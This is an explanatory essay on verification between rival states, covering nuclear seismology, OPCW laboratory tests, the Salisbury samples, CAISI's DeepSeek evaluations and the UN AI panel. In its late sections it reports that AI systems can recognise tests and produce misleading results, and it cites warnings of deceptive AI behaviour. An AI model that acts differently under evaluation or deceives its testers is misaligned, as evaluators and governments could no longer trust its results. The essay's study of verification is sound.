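The value of *a* depends on the rock. The old, cold rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves well, while the hotter rock under the American site in Nevada absorbs more of their energy. Suppose that *a* is 4.4 in Kazakhstan and 4.1 in Nevada. A 100-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of 5.9, but an analyst who used the Nevada value would estimate its yield at about 250 kilotons and report a violation. A neutral analyst who used the Nevada value would make the same false accusation, so seismologists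 needed better data from Kazakhstan to avoid the error.

On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three monitoring stations around each country's main nuclear test site. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986), American scientists had installed the first Western station at a Soviet test site by mid-July. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes plans to put more sensitive instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep, where they could detect explosions at the site as small as a few tons.

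Moscow had suspended its nuclear tests at the time, so the stations had no Soviet tests to detect, but they could record how seismic waves travelled through the local rock. According to a grant summary on Grantome, earlier regional data had come only from stations to the south, in Iran, Afghanistan and India, and waves travelling there crossed geologically active areas.

Each tie added something different:

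| Tie | What it added | What it could not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon funding | Methods, instruments and trained seismologists | Access to Soviet territory |
| NRDC | A private partner that could make an agreement without a treaty | Official standing, or permission for Soviet scientists to visit the American sites |
| Soviet Academy of Sciences | Land near the test site and Soviet consent | Independence from the Soviet state |
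| University seismologists | The skill to run the stations and analyse the data | Political authority to settle a dispute |

NRDC called itself an "honest broker", but it wanted a test ban, and the stated purpose of its project was to show that verification was no obstacle to one. Like the missile-shield panel that Parnas left, NRDC assumed the answer to its project's main question. The assumption did less harm here because other seismologists could analyse the recordings and disagree.

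Although the project was private, it also depended on governments. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly criticised it. The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the administration's preferred device for measuring large explosions. The Soviets had not accepted these conditions by November, when a team of their seismologists was due in the United States to help NRDC choose the sites without visiting them.

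*Советско-американский проект*, by the Russian writers Amramina and Pilipenko, credits the project with getting stalled test-ban talks moving. They say it showed both governments that the methods worked and that the accusations about Soviet yields were mistaken. They may give it too much credit, since Soviet policy was already changing under Mikhail Gorbachev. But in 1988 the two governments took up the idea of on-site measurement, and each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site.

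Access to Soviet records followed. *Report of a visit to the Borovoye Geophysical Observatory* (Richards and Ekstrom, 1991) described a station in northern Kazakhstan that had recorded seismic data digitally since 1966. Researchers later compared Western estimates of Soviet yields with official figures. *Historic Soviet nuclear test site offers insights* (2008) quotes one of them, Paul Richards, as saying the comparisons suggested that "today we can do a very good job indeed" of monitoring tests.

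The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, but a neutral organisation already runs its international monitoring network and sends the data to member states, which draw their own conclusions. Because any state with competent seismologists can check its analysis, the organisation does not have to persuade anyone that the analysis is right.

### Blind tests for chemical laboratories

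Chemical evidence is harder to share because inspectors have to collect samples and get them to a laboratory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning these weapons, sends samples to designated laboratories in its member states. In August 2024, OPCW (2024) listed 30 laboratories in 25 countries for environmental samples such as soil.

Some of these laboratories have close military ties, but the OPCW tests their abilities and does not exclude them for those ties. Forensic's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes how the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, takes part in the tests that designated laboratories have to pass. Australian Defence Magazine's *DST seeks greater role in enforcing chemical weapons ban* reports that Australia's defence science laboratory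 earned designation in 2016 for testing blood plasma and urine.

The test for environmental samples works roughly like this:

1. One laboratory prepares the samples, and another marks the results.
2. Each candidate receives six samples and has 15 days to analyse them and report.
3. It has to identify any chemicals relevant to the treaty without knowing which ones to expect. One or two may not be in any database, so chemists may have to make a compound themselves to confirm what they have found.
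4. A laboratory gets an A if it identifies every planted chemical with enough supporting data. A presentation by Atas lists what earns a fail, including a late report and any claim to have found a chemical that is not there.
5. To keep its status, a laboratory needs at least two As and a B in its three most recent tests, under the rules in OPCW (2022). If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and stops sending it real samples.

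The penalty for false alarms matters most to a rival, because a laboratory that reports nerve agents where there are none could help start a war.

According to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a designated laboratory testing a real sample receives three unlabelled containers, which hold the real sample, a control and a blank. If the laboratory reports a nerve agent in the blank, the OPCW knows that something has gone wrong. At least two laboratories must analyse any sample sent away for testing, and the inspected country can keep a share for its own chemists.

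These checks are better at catching careless laboratories than dishonest ones. A laboratory could analyse all three containers correctly and then lie about the result, though it would have to expect a second laboratory to tell the same lie.

### Russia and the Salisbury samples

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Porton Down, a British military laboratory, identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and had no reason to trust Porton Down's finding.

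Britain asked the OPCW to check the finding. Its team collected its own samples, including blood, and took portions of the samples British officials had gathered. On 12 April, the OPCW reported that its designated laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. It did not say who had made or used the poison.

Two days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory had found BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, in the samples. He presented this as evidence of a cover-up. The claim was potentially damaging because Spiez had received the highest rating in an OPCW proficiency test, as Swissinfo had reported earlier. The OPCW replied that a chemical used to make BZ had been in the control sample, a routine quality check that its own laboratory had prepared, and had nothing to do with Salisbury.

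The OPCW's secrecy made his claim harder to rebut. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that the organisation does not disclose which laboratories work on a case, and that they all sign strict confidentiality agreements. This secrecy protects the laboratories from pressure, but it also kept outsiders from reading the Spiez report to see what each container held.

A suspicious state might also ask who did the testing. If 15 of the 30 laboratories were in countries allied with the accuser, and the OPCW chose two at random, the chance that both came from allied countries would be:

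(15 ÷ 30) × (14 ÷ 29) = 24%

The OPCW could remove this objection by letting the accused country choose one laboratory from the approved list. That probably would not have satisfied Moscow, which had much to lose by accepting the finding. But a finding can be useful without persuading the accused. The OPCW's report gave countries that trusted neither Britain nor Russia more evidence than Porton Down's word alone.

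### Weapons scientists in the 1990s

American and Russian nuclear weapons scientists built trust without a neutral body between them. Some had met during the joint measurements of 1988. In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore visited their Russian counterparts in cities long closed to foreigners. The laboratories began with joint experiments in basic physics. By 1994, they were working together to protect Russian plutonium and enriched uranium from theft.

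These scientists belonged fully to opposing sides, but that helped them. They could tell from a conversation whether the other person understood the subject, and they knew which questions a colleague would have to refuse to answer. An outsider from a neutral country might have needed to ask about secrets to learn as much.

The United States and Russia also had overlapping interests. Neither wanted a thief to steal plutonium, so both benefited when an American reported a weak lock in a Russian storeroom. An AI test meant to show that one army's drones pose no threat to another would have no such common purpose. The Russian laboratories were also short of money, and the United States paid for much of the work.

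The specialists could work together only while their governments allowed it. At the end of 2014, after annexing Crimea, Russia ended most of the joint work on securing nuclear material, even though the scientists still believed one another.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, has published two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It presented the first, in 2025, as a contest. In the announcement on the NIST website, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) reported the "adversary AI" label to readers in Hong Kong.

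CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on the same tests, as an impartial assessor would, but its choice of tests left it open to criticism. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. That finding is useful, but a Chinese reader could fairly ask whether CAISI had looked as hard for misleading American narratives.

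The second evaluation is more technical and easier to check. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was two months old. CAISI ran the model itself on cloud computers instead of relying on DeepSeek's service. It could do this because V4 Pro is "open-weight", meaning anyone can download the trained model. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

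The two companies' models can be compared across CAISI's nine tests by taking simple averages of its scores:

| Tests | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Six tests that other groups developed and CAISI did not class as held out | 87% | 88% |
| CAISI's own hacking test | 46% | 32% |
| Two non-public tests, one of them built by CAISI | 62% | 45% |

These averages are simpler than CAISI's method, but they show where the disagreement comes from. DeepSeek's model did as well as Anthropic's on the six tests that a Chinese laboratory could most easily repeat, but fell behind on the tests that CAISI had built or that outsiders could not see.

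CAISI may well be right, since hidden questions are less likely to have leaked into a model's training data. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to report. But hiding the questions also makes the test harder to check. The OPCW deals with a similar problem by having an international body hold the secret samples, whereas CAISI belongs to one of the competing states.

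The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows a widening gap between the US and China, with an Artificial Analysis index that shows a fairly steady one. The chart and the index use different tests, so the difference does not prove bias, but a Chinese official who dislikes CAISI's result can cite the other.

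China's public replies to American claims about its models have mostly questioned American motives. In September 2026, three American security agencies said that Chinese companies had copied capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. China's Commerce Ministry called this groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also argued that companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. In July, the trade researcher Zhou Mi had attributed similar claims to American anxiety about China's progress, according to Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026).

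These replies were to accusations of copying, not to CAISI's scores. They are poor evidence of what Chinese specialists think of Western safety institutes, since a state newspaper chooses which experts to quote. Chinese engineers who work on the same problems might take CAISI's methods more seriously than a ministry spokesman does, as weapons scientists once did with their rivals' work, but these engineers have had few official chances to say so. China was not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States and its partners launched in November 2024.

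### The UN panel's remit

The closest thing to a neutral scientific body on AI is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must declare conflicts of interest, and no more than two share a nationality. The panel has two members each from China and the United States, and others from Russia, Iran and Israel.

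The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the panel's work to "the non‑military domain", so the panel may not study military AI. Diplomats made this limit more explicit as they negotiated. An early draft mentioned the non-military domain only in describing an earlier agreement. The next draft stated that the resolution did not touch military development or use. By July, a further draft had the final wording, which also applies the limit to the panel's activities.

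The exclusion may have been needed to get governments to agree, since few armies would welcome foreign scientists asking about their weapons. Even with it, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the members, whom the General Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records the American complaint that the panel was a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained, partly because it believed that the Russian nominee helped to manage a large state-owned bank.

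Ukraine's objection shows a problem with the neutral-assessor view. A body can try to be neutral by choosing members from no side or by balancing members from all sides. Almost all leading AI specialists belong to a side, so the UN chose balance, and each government can then object to its rival's members. As a partial remedy, Britain suggested that the panel publish its rules for handling evidence and disagreement.

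Chinese state media were much friendlier to the UN scientific panel on AI than to American agencies. In July, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) relayed the panel's first findings without objection, including a warning from its co-chair, the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, about growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. This fits the view that rivals listen to neutral bodies, but it was an easy test because the report's summary contained no accusation against China in particular.

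A panel that is neutral between states can still be doubted on other grounds. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN panel's claims to independence need more support, and that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is a political judgement.

Even without the military exclusion, the panel could not certify a weapon, because it reviews existing research rather than running tests. Governments discuss military AI separately. According to the Swedish research institute SIPRI, the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026 on what military AI means for peace and security, but many such talks were still exploratory.

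### Repeating an AI test

In the nuclear and chemical cases, much of the reassurance came from letting a second group check the first. How far this could work for AI depends on the system:

| Evidence | What a rival needs to repeat the test | What could still mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic reading | Instruments within range | Wrong assumptions about the local rock |
| Chemical sample | A share of the sample | Tampering before anyone divides it |
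| Open-weight AI model | The model, the questions and enough computing power | Behaviour that the questions do not bring out |
| Secret military AI model | The owner's consent, the model and realistic missions | A different version in the actual weapon |

A Chinese laboratory can already repeat much of CAISI's work on DeepSeek's model. It could not do the same for the best American models, because their developers do not release the weights and can refuse access.

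Two honest laboratories may also get different results. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time, and an American and a Chinese laboratory each ask it 1,000 randomly chosen questions. Each should expect about 20 dangerous answers, but the two counts could differ by chance by as much as:

1.96 × √(2 × 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 12

One state might report 14 and the other 26. Unless they had agreed beforehand how large a difference would matter, each could accuse the other of cheating.

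Unlike an explosion, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A Chinese official could say the same of American models, and in either case repeating the test might only produce the same wrong result.

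Rivals could still adapt the OPCW's procedure for open-weight models. An international organiser could give American and Chinese laboratories three unlabelled copies of a model, one with a hidden fault, one with a known fault as a control, and one with no added fault. Laboratories that found the faults without reporting false ones would qualify to test real models, and one laboratory from each country would test each model. The blinding would be imperfect, because engineers might recognise a Chinese or American model from the way it answers. The UN panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models, so the organiser would have to rely on American and Chinese evaluators, much as the OPCW relies on military chemists.

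Secret military models are much harder to check, because an army that handed one over would show its enemy how to defeat it. Nuclear scientists had a similar problem in the late 1990s, when the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. Their solution was an "information barrier", a device that takes the measurement but shows only a pass or a fail. The countries never put the system into regular use. The owner has to trust that such a device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to trust that nobody has rigged it.

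Inspectors could run agreed tests on an AI model in a sealed computer that releases only the verdict. They would then need to confirm that the army had installed the same model in its weapons. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files, would reveal any change. If one drone in ten carried a different model, checking 29 drones at random would find at least one of the altered ones about 95% of the time. But the army could replace the software as soon as the inspectors left, far more quickly than it could rebuild a missile. A rival may therefore place more trust in promises it can monitor itself, such as a promise to keep armed drones away from a border.
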